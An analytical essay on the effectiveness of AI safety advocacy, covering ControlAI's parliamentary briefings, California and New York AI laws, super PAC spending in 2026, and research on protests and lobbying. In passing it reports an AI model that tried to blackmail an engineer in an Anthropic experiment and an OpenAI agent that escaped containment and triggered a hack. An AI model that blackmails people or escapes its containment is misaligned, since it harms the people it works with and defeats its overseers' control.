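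| Campaign and signers counted | Signers | Months | Parliamentary staff | Signers per month | Signers per staff-month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, all signers | 125 | 16 | 3 | 7.8 | 2.6 |
| ControlAI, MPs and peers | 93 | 16 | 3 | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| ControlAI, MPs and peers, from September 2024 | 93 | 20 | 3 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| ControlAI, MPs only | 46 | 16 | 3 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Zero Hour, MPs and peers | 246 | 66 | 1–2 | 3.7 | 1.9–3.7 |
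| Zero Hour, MPs only | 192 | 66 | 1–2 | 2.9 | 1.5–2.9 |
| People's Pledge, MPs only | 87 | 12 | 3–5 | 7.3 | 1.5–2.4 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, MPs | 50 | 36 | 0.5–2 | 1.4 | 0.7–2.8 |
| Friends of the Earth, MPs only | 412 | 42 | 10–20 | 9.8 | 0.5–1.0 |

ControlAI has gained more signers per month than Zero Hour or the People's Pledge only if its signers in the devolved legislatures are included. The People's Pledge recruited MPs two and a half times as fast as ControlAI. Zero Hour recruited MPs at the same monthly rate as ControlAI, with fewer parliamentary staff. Zero Hour's rate is an average over five and a half years, and most campaigns gain supporters fastest at the start, so it may have recruited MPs faster than ControlAI did over the same period after launch.

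The comparison begins in December 2024, but ControlAI later dated its first briefings to September 2024. Counting from September makes the campaign 20 months long and lowers all its rates by a fifth.

ControlAI looks better than Zero Hour if the calculation includes everyone who worked for each campaign. ControlAI had 9 to 15 employees and gained about 0.4 to 0.6 Westminster signers per staff-month. Zero Hour had about 15 people over a much longer period and gained about 0.25. The People's Pledge did better than either, with 1.2 to 1.8. The figures for ControlAI and Zero Hour may be too low, because some of ControlAI's employees worked on media or other countries, and most of Zero Hour's people were volunteers who may have worked only a few hours a week.

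The comparison's claim that ControlAI reached about 8.9% of all parliamentarians is probably too favourable as well. That share implies a total of 1,400, roughly the number of MPs and peers. The calculation therefore seems to include the 32 devolved signers but not the roughly 280 seats in their legislatures. Adding those seats lowers the share to about 7.4%.

The paper's better argument is that ControlAI had a harder subject. Britain already had a climate change law when Zero Hour started, and 61% of the public wanted an EU referendum before the People's Pledge launched. The People's Pledge also had a wealthy chairman and got Boris Johnson's signature within ten days, while ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament.

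But a new subject can also be easier, because politicians haven't yet taken sides and no constituents are angry about it. This one also wasn't completely new, since ControlAI's statement asks the government to keep an existing promise. The paper rates the ControlAI statement as a "high" commitment, the same as Zero Hour's. That is generous to ControlAI, because Zero Hour's supporters endorsed a particular bill. ControlAI's September letter deserves the rating more.

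The comparison also shows that the number of signatures is a poor guide to results. Friends of the Earth has one of the lowest rates of signatures per staff-month, and the MPs who supported it had only signed a parliamentary motion, which is easy for an MP to do. But about 200,000 people had also written to their MPs, and more than 100 organisations had joined the coalition. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began, and it became law two years later. ControlAI's allies praise it for avoiding the expense of mobilising the public, but that mobilisation may be why Friends of the Earth succeeded.

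A campaign can also lose supporters at an election. The Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 MPs at its peak, and 49 after the Conservatives lost in 2024. ControlAI's supporters come from several parties, so one party's defeat would do it less damage.

### Who meets ministers

Most of the politicians ControlAI meets are backbenchers, who can't introduce a government bill or promise it parliamentary time. Ministers can, and AI companies meet them far more often than ControlAI does. For the same comparison, lgonza used official records from October 2024 to December 2025 and counted 530 meetings between ministers and AI companies or other supporters of the industry, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI, the industry had 314 meetings, or about five a week, and ControlAI had none.

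In that department's meetings about AI, industry outnumbered all others by 8.7 to one. Google and DeepMind had 37 meetings, while all the non-industry groups combined had 28. These figures don't quite match, since 314 industry meetings against 28 would be about 11 to one, but the gap is large by any reasonable count. The true gap could be larger or smaller, because the records leave out informal contacts and meetings with ministers' special advisers. ControlAI, for example, has briefed the prime minister's office.

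Ministers have ordinary reasons to meet firms that might invest in Britain, and they might have rejected Sobel's ban without hearing from any of them, so these numbers don't show that the companies talked ministers out of regulation. ControlAI has won over many people who can ask for a law, but the government's answers to Sobel show the limits of its approach, since it has persuaded few of the people who decide whether one passes.

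CeSIA concentrates on officials, and its experience suggests they are harder to persuade. Some stayed sceptical even after Anthropic released Mythos. A backbencher can show concern by signing a statement, whereas an official who accepts the same argument may have to find money to act on it or defend it against another department. That could explain why ControlAI and CeSIA differ so much on how easy persuasion is. CeSIA also doesn't ask officials for signatures, so nobody can compare the two groups' success rates.

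### Canada, Germany and the United States

ControlAI has begun to use the same method abroad. According to Andrea Miotti, it had one employee in Canada and one in Germany in March 2026, and together they had briefed more than 100 lawmakers. By May, the employee in Canada had met about 100 lawmakers in nine months. That is about 11 per staff-month, compared with 3 in Britain, so the method can get meetings outside Britain too.

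According to Miotti, the Canadian work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. Witnesses included Malo Bourgon of MIRI, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the AI professor David Krueger, as well as Miotti and a colleague. A hearing gives campaigners more time than a briefing and puts their evidence on the public record. But because so many of the witnesses came from the AI safety community, the hearings are better evidence of the campaigners' access than of what Canadian politicians believe.

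In the United States, ControlAI had met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices by May 2026, with little more than one full-time employee. It now reports more than 100 briefings "for members of Congress and staff". This total is hard to compare with the British one because it includes briefings for aides, who may never tell the politician about them and can't sign a statement on the politician's behalf. ControlAI hasn't reported an American coalition like the one in Britain.

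ControlAI asks American politicians for more than it first asked of British ones. It wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and it refuses to support measures it thinks don't deal with extinction, including a moratorium on data centres. This helps keep its message from being diluted, as Anton Leicht predicted would happen in a broad movement, but it rules out an alliance with some of the politicians most critical of AI companies.

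Other campaigners had tried briefing Congress before ControlAI did. Akash Wasil, who co-wrote the 2022 proposal on "buying time", had roughly 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023 and found them more open to the subject than he had expected. His account shows that the early reluctance to approach politicians rested partly on an untested guess about how they would react. But it describes one person's meetings a few months after ChatGPT became famous, and staff can be curious about an idea without recommending it to the lawmakers they work for.

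Thomas Larsen, one of Wasil's co-authors, founded the Center for AI Policy to do such work full time. In 2024 it published a model bill that would have required companies to get a federal permit to build the most dangerous AI systems. ControlAI's British campaign started with a statement and moved on to legislation, whereas the Center for AI Policy gave politicians a complete and demanding law near the beginning. The bill never became law, but Congress passes few bills of any kind, so its failure is weak evidence about which order works better.

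The organisation ran out of money and closed in 2025, after most of the donors Jason Green-Lowe approached turned it down. Its closure is therefore better evidence of what donors thought of this kind of advocacy than of how Congress responded to it. It also ended the work before anyone could see whether several years of meetings would produce more than one or two years of them.

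## Laws and elections: did advocacy change the outcome?

California and New York have passed laws on the most powerful AI systems after campaigns by AI safety groups. These laws are the best evidence that advocacy can change policy, although both are weaker than the bills the groups first supported. Incidents seem to determine when members of Congress act, but the first to act have usually worried about AI for some time. Super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million on congressional races in 2026 without clearly helping either side of the argument.

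### California's veto and the law that followed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in 2024. It would have required companies to test their largest models for catastrophic dangers and keep the ability to shut them down. Companies could also have been sued if their neglect led to a disaster. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety sponsored the bill, which in California usually means helping to draft it. Advocates therefore had a large part in creating it, but less influence on the governor, Gavin Newsom. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reports that Anthropic tentatively supported an amended version, but Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it was too broad and might stifle innovation.

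Newsom agreed in his veto message that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, so a campaign that judged its success by what politicians say about the danger would have wrongly counted him as a supporter. AI companies and venture capitalists had lobbied against the bill, and Buck Shlegeris thinks they probably persuaded him. That's plausible, but the governor of a state with a large technology industry could have had the same objections without being lobbied.

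Nate Soares thought it was a mistake for SB 1047 to avoid the subject of extinction. He wanted the bill to state that it addressed a looming danger described by scientists and industry leaders, and to include measures that matched that danger. He suspected that the bill had turned Ted Cruz and JD Vance against what they saw as an attempt to regulate an ordinary young industry, and he thought it might have made Newsom and Nancy Pelosi more opposed to doing much.

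Shlegeris replied that a stricter bill would have been easier to attack, and asked who would have switched from opposing it to supporting it. The companies and investors surely wouldn't have. Soares didn't name anyone, but answered that he had wanted a different bill, not the same one with more restrictions. He recalled thinking at the time that it would be less likely to pass but would do more for the public debate, though he admitted this could be hindsight. The two men disagreed about whether a bold bill that fails does more good than a modest one that might pass, but hardly about which was likelier to pass. Shlegeris thought SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover.

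Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was even further from what Soares wanted. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and they emphasised transparency. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It leaves out the shutdown requirement and most of the liability that had made SB 1047 controversial. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

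By then Anthropic had endorsed the new bill, and advances in AI had won over at least one prominent opponent of the old one, Dean Ball. Nobody can tell how much these changes mattered to Newsom compared with the bill's milder text. But he would probably have had no such bill to sign without the two years Wiener and the advocates had worked on the subject, and the defeat of SB 1047 led him to ask for the advice that SB 53 followed.

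### New York copies California

New York's RAISE Act began as a tougher bill than California's SB 53. Alex Bores, a Democratic state assembly member and former computer engineer, wrote it with a state senator. A software trade group urged lawmakers to withdraw the bill, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, but they passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. She presented it as building on California's rules while the federal government lagged behind.

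That explanation suggests that the Californian campaign had an effect outside California. A governor who worries about driving companies away takes less risk by copying a rule those companies already have to follow. The explanation also suggests that advocates in New York had limited power over the bill's contents, since Hochul moved the text towards a law the industry had already accepted. Both laws mostly require companies to disclose information, and neither would stop a company from building superintelligence.

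### The ban on state laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. AI safety groups had lobbied against it, but so had 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, whose own powers were at stake. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator who led the effort to remove it, talked about protecting children, musicians and conservatives from large technology companies.

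Some opponents did mention rogue AI. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes a member of Congress who was "not voting for the development of skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. But in the same sentence, the member also objected to "destroying federalism" by taking away states' rights. That objection would have been enough for many Republicans even without warnings about superintelligence.

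A single group could have mattered despite the 99–1 vote against the ban, because Blackburn had agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz for a shorter ban and abandoned the deal only the day before the vote. After that, the ban was going to lose, and its remaining supporters had little reason to defend it. An advocate who helped to change her mind could claim a good deal of credit. The reasons she gave suggest that child safety groups and the music industry influenced her more than people worried about extinction did. AI safety groups were a useful part of the coalition, but the ban might well have failed without them.

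The Trump administration has kept fighting state laws in other ways. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill.

### A $27 million primary

The state laws also drew a well-funded opponent. In August 2025 investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that this might never have happened if Anthropic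 hadn't tried to advance state laws.

A rival network, Public First, followed a few months later to support stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Anthropic has given millions to an associated non-profit on the condition that the money isn't spent on elections.

The two networks fought hardest over Bores, who ran for Congress in a Manhattan district in 2026. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him before the Democratic primary in June. By Rogelberg's count, Public First and other groups that favour AI safety rules spent $19 million supporting him. Bores lost to another state legislator, Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote.

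The result gave Leading the Future little to celebrate. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, supports a moratorium on building data centres, and promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores. He also told both sides' backers that he wouldn't take direction from them. Nathan Calvin of the youth organisation Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until the attacks made him famous. That may be partly true, but other groups were spending more than twice as much to praise him, so his rise doesn't show that the attacks backfired.

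His defeat also doesn't show that voters rejected AI safety. Lasher was the favourite, and NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports that a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help him. Rogelberg also cites a survey of more than 6,000 people, which found that AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. The result does suggest that spending $19 million has little effect when the leading candidates agree on the subject and most voters care more about something else.

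Super PACs can also work by frightening politicians they never target. Bores warned that the spending against him would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI, according to Newsday (2026). Bills that lawmakers were too afraid to write would be hard to count, but Fiefia openly criticised the industry's money and won his race for the Utah Senate the same day.

### What the November results show

Leading the Future became much more cautious after June. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts its general election spending at about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, so its overall win rate is nearly useless as evidence that the spending changed outcomes. For example, White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reports that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that the AI groups copied, won all 74 races in which its candidate was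 the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

The table shows seven closely watched races in which AI money was spent on one side, some of it in the primaries. The figures come from Sataua and from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | Spending by groups that want light regulation | Spending by groups that want stronger rules | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
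| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Graham (Republican) | None listed | Andrews (Democrat) |
| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Flint (Republican) | None listed | Forstag (Democrat) |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Buckhout (Republican) | $612,000 against Buckhout | Davis (Democrat) |
| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 for Moskowitz (Democrat) | $857,000 for Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz (Democrat) |
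| Colorado, 8th District | None listed | $1.6 million for Rutinel (Democrat) or against his opponent | Rutinel (Democrat) |
| Alabama, 2nd District | None listed | $960,000 for Marques (Republican) | Figures (Democrat) |
| Nebraska, Senate | None listed | $274,000 for Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts (Republican) |

The groups that want stronger rules were on the winning side in three of their five races, and their opponents were on the winning side in one of four. Party explains these results better than the groups' positions on AI do. AI groups of either kind won all three races where they took the Democratic side, but only one of the six where they took the Republican side. Democrats won control of Congress that night, and most of these races would probably have ended the same way without any AI money.

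Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, according to Stan, and Annie Andrews won in South Carolina after nicknaming her opponent "Data Center Darline". *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also credits anger about data centres with helping the Democrats. This anger is a political force, but it grew out of a different complaint from the one MIRI and ControlAI make, and new members of Congress who owe their seats to it have promised voters nothing about superintelligence.

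The spending may also have pushed the parties further apart. In late October, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) found that groups sceptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. Public First has a Republican arm, and some of these groups have nothing to do with AI safety, but Republicans who win despite the attacks may not distinguish AI safety groups from the others.

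### Forty members of Congress

The number of members of Congress who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control grew from "a handful" in early 2023 to forty by mid-2026. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* puts the doubling time at roughly 5.5 months. It cites a tracker from AIPN, apparently the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that sends witnesses to congressional hearings.

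The number can't have doubled every 5.5 months for the whole period. If a handful means five members of Congress, the count rose from five to 40 in about 41 months, doubling about once every 14 months. Doubling every 5.5 months would have multiplied it by about 175 instead of eight. The faster rate could still describe the most recent months. *What Washington Says About AGI* found roughly 20 members who took AGI seriously in January 2026, and going from 20 to 40 by the summer would be one doubling in about six months. But that count used a different method, in which one AI model searched for each member's statements and another scored them, and its author calls the process noisy.

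These totals are weak evidence of support for safety. Of the 21 members on the January list, seven were mainly or only worried that China would build AGI first, including Pete Ricketts, the Nebraska senator whom Public First helped. A reader who had recently started working in politics warned that members can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it.

Advocates have clearly influenced what some members of Congress say. At a House hearing on competition with China in June 2025, Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, told Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network that his testimony "makes clear" that superintelligence is among the largest existential threats. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes the whole exchange. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves out the reference to Beall, which makes the remark look like Tokuda's own conclusion.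 With that reference included, the quote is stronger evidence that an advocate influenced what she said but weaker evidence of what she believes. The January list includes her on the basis of "very limited public statements".

Other members at that hearing had different sources. Neal Dunn, a Republican from Florida, asked about an Anthropic experiment in which the company's model tried to blackmail an engineer, according to Zvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the committee, also drew on Hollywood and the rivalry with China. He played a clip from *The Matrix* to illustrate a rogue AI army, then warned that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI", according to the transcript (U.S. Congress, 2025).

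At a House roundtable in April 2026, many members voiced worries about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from most customers because of its skill at hacking. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reports that Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, asked whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Beall was on the panel again, but he warned that the country could lose its competitive edge. Mythos looks like a more important cause of the members' concern than Beall's advocacy.

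Some members of Congress may also have needed little persuading because of their own backgrounds. *What Washington Says About AGI* points out that three of those most concerned about safety have technical backgrounds. Bill Foster used neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer was studying for a master's degree in machine learning in his seventies.

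### Two days after OpenAI's disclosure

The best test of whether incidents or advocates prompt Congress to act came in July 2026. On Tuesday 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped containment during a security test and triggered the hack of Hugging Face. By Thursday, House members had proposed two bills (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, from Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in a "loss-of-control scenario". In the other bill, a bipartisan group of six proposed that companies submit their most powerful models to independent security auditors accredited by the Department of Commerce.

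The incident almost certainly determined the timing. Lieu said the bill addressed "an advanced AI model that has gone rogue", and a two-day gap is too short to be a coincidence. No speech, book or briefing on AI risk has led to federal bills so quickly.

But the sponsors were already concerned before the incident. Lieu had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in 2023, and both he and Moran were on the January list of members who took AGI and its dangers seriously. Congressional staff rarely write a bill from scratch in two days, so some of the text probably already existed. In the Senate, Mark Warner had already proposed that the National Security Agency test the most powerful models before their release, and he cited the incident as proof that he was right. Even earlier, before Mythos or the escape, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill requiring tests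 for loss of control.

Neither incidents nor advocacy alone explains the July bills. If incidents alone were responsible, members who had never shown any interest in AI should have been among the first to respond, and advocacy alone wouldn't explain the timing. Supporters of early briefings predict that an incident will prompt people who already understand its significance to act, which is closer to what happened. It is uncertain how much advocates contributed to that understanding, especially for Lieu. ControlAI could help to settle this by checking whether the congressional offices it had briefed before July were more likely to support the two bills than similar offices it hadn't yet reached.

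Proposing a bill also takes little effort. Members of Congress introduce thousands every session, and few become law. In September, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) still described lawmakers in both parties as floating proposals. By then, the incident had made federal action on loss of control easier to imagine but hadn't led to a law.

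### The superintelligence ban and the White House accord

In September 2026 Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, proposed a far stronger bill. The Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act would outlaw superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Sanders announced the bill on the day OpenAI released Astra, a model Brockman said might be powerful enough to count as AGI.

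Sanders mostly cited the industry's own words. He argued that the heads of the companies admitted they were losing control of the technology. He also cited the Anthropic researcher's widely read resignation post, according to Common Dreams, and invited fellow senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers", as Axios reported. The ban closely resembles what MIRI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute had been asking for, and a senator would be unlikely to arrive at the same demand if nobody had been making it. This is good evidence that campaigners influenced the content of the bill, but weaker evidence that they persuaded Sanders to care, since he was already among the members most worried about AI in January and has spent decades criticising large companies.

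The bill has not become law. President Trump, who opposed a slowdown, took a different approach on 29 September, when AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due a month later.

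Advocates had wanted outside audits for years, and the House bill in July would have made them compulsory. But many other people had also recommended audits, so their inclusion in the accord is only weak evidence that advocates influenced it. The White House had other reasons to act. Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed on OpenAI's escaped agent, voters were angry about AI, and an election was five weeks away. A voluntary agreement also gave the companies something to point to when Congress proposed binding rules. Any of these could explain the accord without the AI safety community's influence, although its members had helped make audits a familiar idea.

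The accord also adopted the campaigners' vocabulary. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence," according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. Anyone counting how often politicians mention superintelligence will now have to check whether they mean a machine that could overpower humanity or AI in general.

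## Evidence from protests, lobbying and other movements

In the United States, large peaceful protests have shifted votes by a percentage point or two, and long conversations on voters' doorsteps have changed attitudes slightly for months. The average effect of campaign advertising shortly before a general election is about zero, and four experiments with lobbyists found no sign that lobbying changed legislators' positions. These studies used random assignment or a close substitute, which studies of AI outreach have rarely done outside surveys. But nearly all of these findings concern subjects that voters and politicians already knew well.

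### What rain shows about protests

People protest about things they already care about, so a place with large protests might have changed its politics anyway. *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* (2026), from Climate Emergency Fund, which funds climate protest, cites a typical study with this problem. American states with more climate protests had lower carbon dioxide emissions between 1990 and 2007, even after the researchers controlled for residents' ideology. The protests may have helped, but a state with little heavy industry might have had both low emissions and more people willing to protest.

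Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, used rain to get around this problem. On 15 April 2009, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended more than 500 rallies of the Tea Party, a new conservative movement against taxes and government spending. It rained in some counties that day, while others with the same usual chance of rain stayed dry. Rain keeps some people at home for reasons unrelated to their politics, so comparing these counties is a little like running an experiment.

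In the congressional elections of November 2010, the dry counties cast more Republican votes, by 1.04% of their population. The estimates imply that rain had kept away protesters equal to about 0.083% of the population. In a county of 100,000 people, that means 83 fewer protesters and 1,040 fewer Republican votes:

1,040 ÷ 83 ≈ 12.5 votes per missing protester

The division assumes that rain affected votes only by reducing attendance, but rain might also have made the rallies shorter and duller. The difference between wet and dry counties doesn't depend on this assumption.

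Madestam and colleagues think a single afternoon of rallies had such a large effect because people met there, formed local groups and then persuaded their neighbours. Dry counties had about 13% more local Tea Party organisers the following year, and their 2010 rallies were roughly twice as large as they would otherwise have been. Their representatives in Congress also voted more conservatively.

Anton Leicht argues that politicians discount organised protests because such protests reveal less about what other voters think. Yet the weather, which reveals nothing about what voters think, changed how politicians voted, and the effect didn't fade as they learned more about their districts. A protest that builds local groups may therefore work even if politicians know it was organised. For AI campaigners, this makes what happens after a march at least as important as the number of marchers.

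But Tea Party supporters could vote Republican, whereas voters who leave an AI protest determined to stop superintelligence have no party to vote for and, in most districts, no candidate who has made it a priority.

### Five natural experiments

In *Do Protests Work?* (2025), Michael Dickens, who also ranked the AI video channels, looked for every study of this quality that measured the real-world effects of protests. He found five, and put the chance that protests work in some contexts at 90%. He disclosed that he had donated to PauseAI US and would prefer to find that protests work.

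| Protests | Outcome | Estimated effect, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth Day, 1970 | Favourable environmental attitudes, years later | +0.90 | 0.53 |
| Tea Party, 2009 | Republican share of the vote | +1.55 | 0.69 |
| Women's March, 2017 | Share of the vote won by women | +2.48 | 0.64 |
| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | Democratic share of the vote | +2.7 | 1.2 |
| Riots of April 1968 | Democratic share of the vote in mostly white counties | −5.56 | 2.48 |

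Dickens rejected the Black Lives Matter result because rain also predicted votes in six of the nine other periods the researchers checked. If rain mattered only because it kept protesters at home, rain in those periods shouldn't have predicted votes. The rain on the protest days may therefore have reflected some other difference between counties.

The Earth Day study passed the same check. Rain on 22 April 1970 predicted more birth defects (which pollution can cause) a decade later, while rain on the surrounding days didn't. The study also found a clearer effect on the attitudes of people who were under 20 at the time (+1.67 points) than on those of the whole population. If this is right, a day of demonstrations influenced some young people for years, whereas the statement about AI and jobs in Battiston and colleagues' experiment had no detectable effect after two months.

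Dickens averaged the Tea Party, Women's March and Earth Day results and found a gain of 1.59 points. That average is hard to interpret because it combines votes for a party, votes for women and answers to a survey. He also worried that other researchers had found no effect and never published their results. When he added one imaginary study showing no effect for each real study, the average fell to 0.80 points, barely distinguishable from chance.

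All the peaceful protests in the table were huge, nationwide and American. Dickens points out that they can't have been far outside the Overton window, and that a more radical demand might be more likely to backfire. A worldwide halt to AI development is a more radical demand than lower taxes. His review is good evidence that mass protest can change votes, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a hundred people protesting outside an office in San Francisco.

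The evidence that protests change laws is weaker still. According to Dickens's review, Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, had medium confidence that protests can shift votes by 2–5% and public opinion by up to 10%, but low confidence that they influence policy or policymakers' beliefs.

### The riots of 1968

The riots in the table followed the assassination of Martin Luther King. The political scientist Omar Wasow used rain in the week after King's death to estimate how the riots affected that November's presidential election. Rain earlier or later in April, when there were few riots, didn't predict the result. In Wasow's simulations of the election without the riots, the Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon about 75% of the time.

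Wasow found that peaceful civil rights protests helped the Democrats by about 1.6 points, but Dickens gives this estimate little weight because it comes from comparing similar counties rather than from using rainfall as a natural experiment. The evidence that violence backfired is therefore stronger than the evidence that peaceful protest in the same decade worked.

Ryan Enos, another political scientist, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that racial tension was near its peak in the 1960s and that the destruction then was far greater than in recent unrest. The lesson for AI is limited for similar reasons, because white voters in 1968 were reacting to more than a hundred riots and to their own fears about race and crime, while violence against AI companies has so far involved a few individuals.

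### Talking to voters

Protests reach most people through the news, but campaigners can also speak to voters directly. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. Each compared voters whom a real campaign had contacted, by mail, phone, advertising or knocking on doors, with similar voters it hadn't. In the two months before a general election, contact had an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. Kalla and Broockman's best guess was that campaigns persuade one in 800 of the voters they contact, and the most optimistic figure they could justify was one in 175.

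Contact many months before the election did seem to work when researchers measured its effect immediately, but the effect had shrunk in the two earlier studies that measured it again later. By election day, most voters have heard the competing arguments and know which candidate belongs to their party.

Campaigns did persuade people in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where party labels can't guide them. This is encouraging for AI campaigners while the parties still lack settled positions on superintelligence. They would probably find it easier to persuade voters to pass a ballot measure on AI than to switch parties over the issue. The advantage would shrink if party leaders told voters which side to take, and early gains in polls could disappear once AI companies began advertising against a measure.

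Long conversations have a better record. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) describes three experiments in which 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 voters about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. In the first, some canvassers only gave arguments for more inclusive immigration policies, while others gave the same arguments but also told stories about immigrants, asked voters about their own experiences and listened without judging them. The arguments alone had no detectable effect, but the conversations with stories moved attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, and the change lasted at least four months. Similar conversations about transgender people had the same effect in person and half the effect by phone.

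These results give AI campaigners a reason to tell stories as well as argue. A canvasser who lists the scientists who fear extinction is using the approach that failed on immigration. Arguments may work better on AI, though, because fewer people have a position to defend. Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines raised concern without any conversation, but they didn't check whether the concern lasted.

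It is also unclear what story a canvasser would tell. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, tested narrative strategies separately and found support for "perspective-getting", in which voters hear about the experiences of someone from the group concerned. An immigrant can describe being afraid of deportation, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. A worker replaced by AI or a researcher who resigned from an AI company could tell a true story, but the worker's story may win support for a different law from the one the canvasser wants.

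### Lobbying legislators

ControlAI's conversion rate has no comparison group. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments that each had one. Real lobbyists gave information about bills to randomly chosen members of two American state legislatures. The researchers counted how many legislators publicly supported the bills by co-sponsoring them or posting on Twitter.

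| Date and legislature | Who gave the information, and how | Support without the information | Support with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, Southern state | Citizen advocate, in person | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| 2016, Southern state | Legislature's own staffer, in person | 16.3% | 26.7% |
| 2016, Northern state | College lobbyist, by email | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| 2017, Northern state | College lobbyist, by email and post | 3.4% | 2.4% |
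| 2018, Northern state | Head of a trade association, by email | 0% | 0% |

The citizen advocate was a disabled veteran who knew many of the legislators and met 22 of the 24 assigned to him. If he had counted only the legislators he briefed, he could have reported that 13.5% of his requests led to a co-sponsorship, but legislators he never met co-sponsored the same bills slightly more often. ControlAI's rate could mislead in the same way, although far fewer politicians would probably sign a statement about AI and extinction unprompted than would co-sponsor a bill.

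The staffer gave legislators the same information and did better, partly because, by chance, he presented more popular bills. After adjusting for this, Camp and colleagues put the staffer's effect at 4 percentage points. They conclude that legislators are wary of information from lobbyists. That is plausible, but the advocate's result covers only 96 pairs of legislators and bills, so its margin of error is at least 7 points, and he could have been as persuasive as the staffer.

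Other experiments they describe suggest that it matters who makes the request and where. Yan (2020) found that phone calls from an interest group didn't make state legislators more likely to support its bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. Grose and colleagues (2022) found that lobbying legislators' aides worked only when lobbyists took the aides to dinner instead of meeting them in the capitol building. 50CAN's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), an education advocacy group's digest of such research, adds that constituents and donors find it easier to get meetings.

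The finding about constituents supports ControlAI's practice of asking the public to write to lawmakers, though a phone call from a voter may have more influence than a template email. The other findings are harder to apply because legislators already had opinions about veterans and colleges, and a one-page sheet about a college grant was unlikely to surprise them. Most of the British politicians ControlAI meets know AI mainly as ChatGPT, so they have more to learn from a briefing. They may also trust a researcher employed by Parliament more than a campaigner, which would be a reason to brief Parliament's research staff too.

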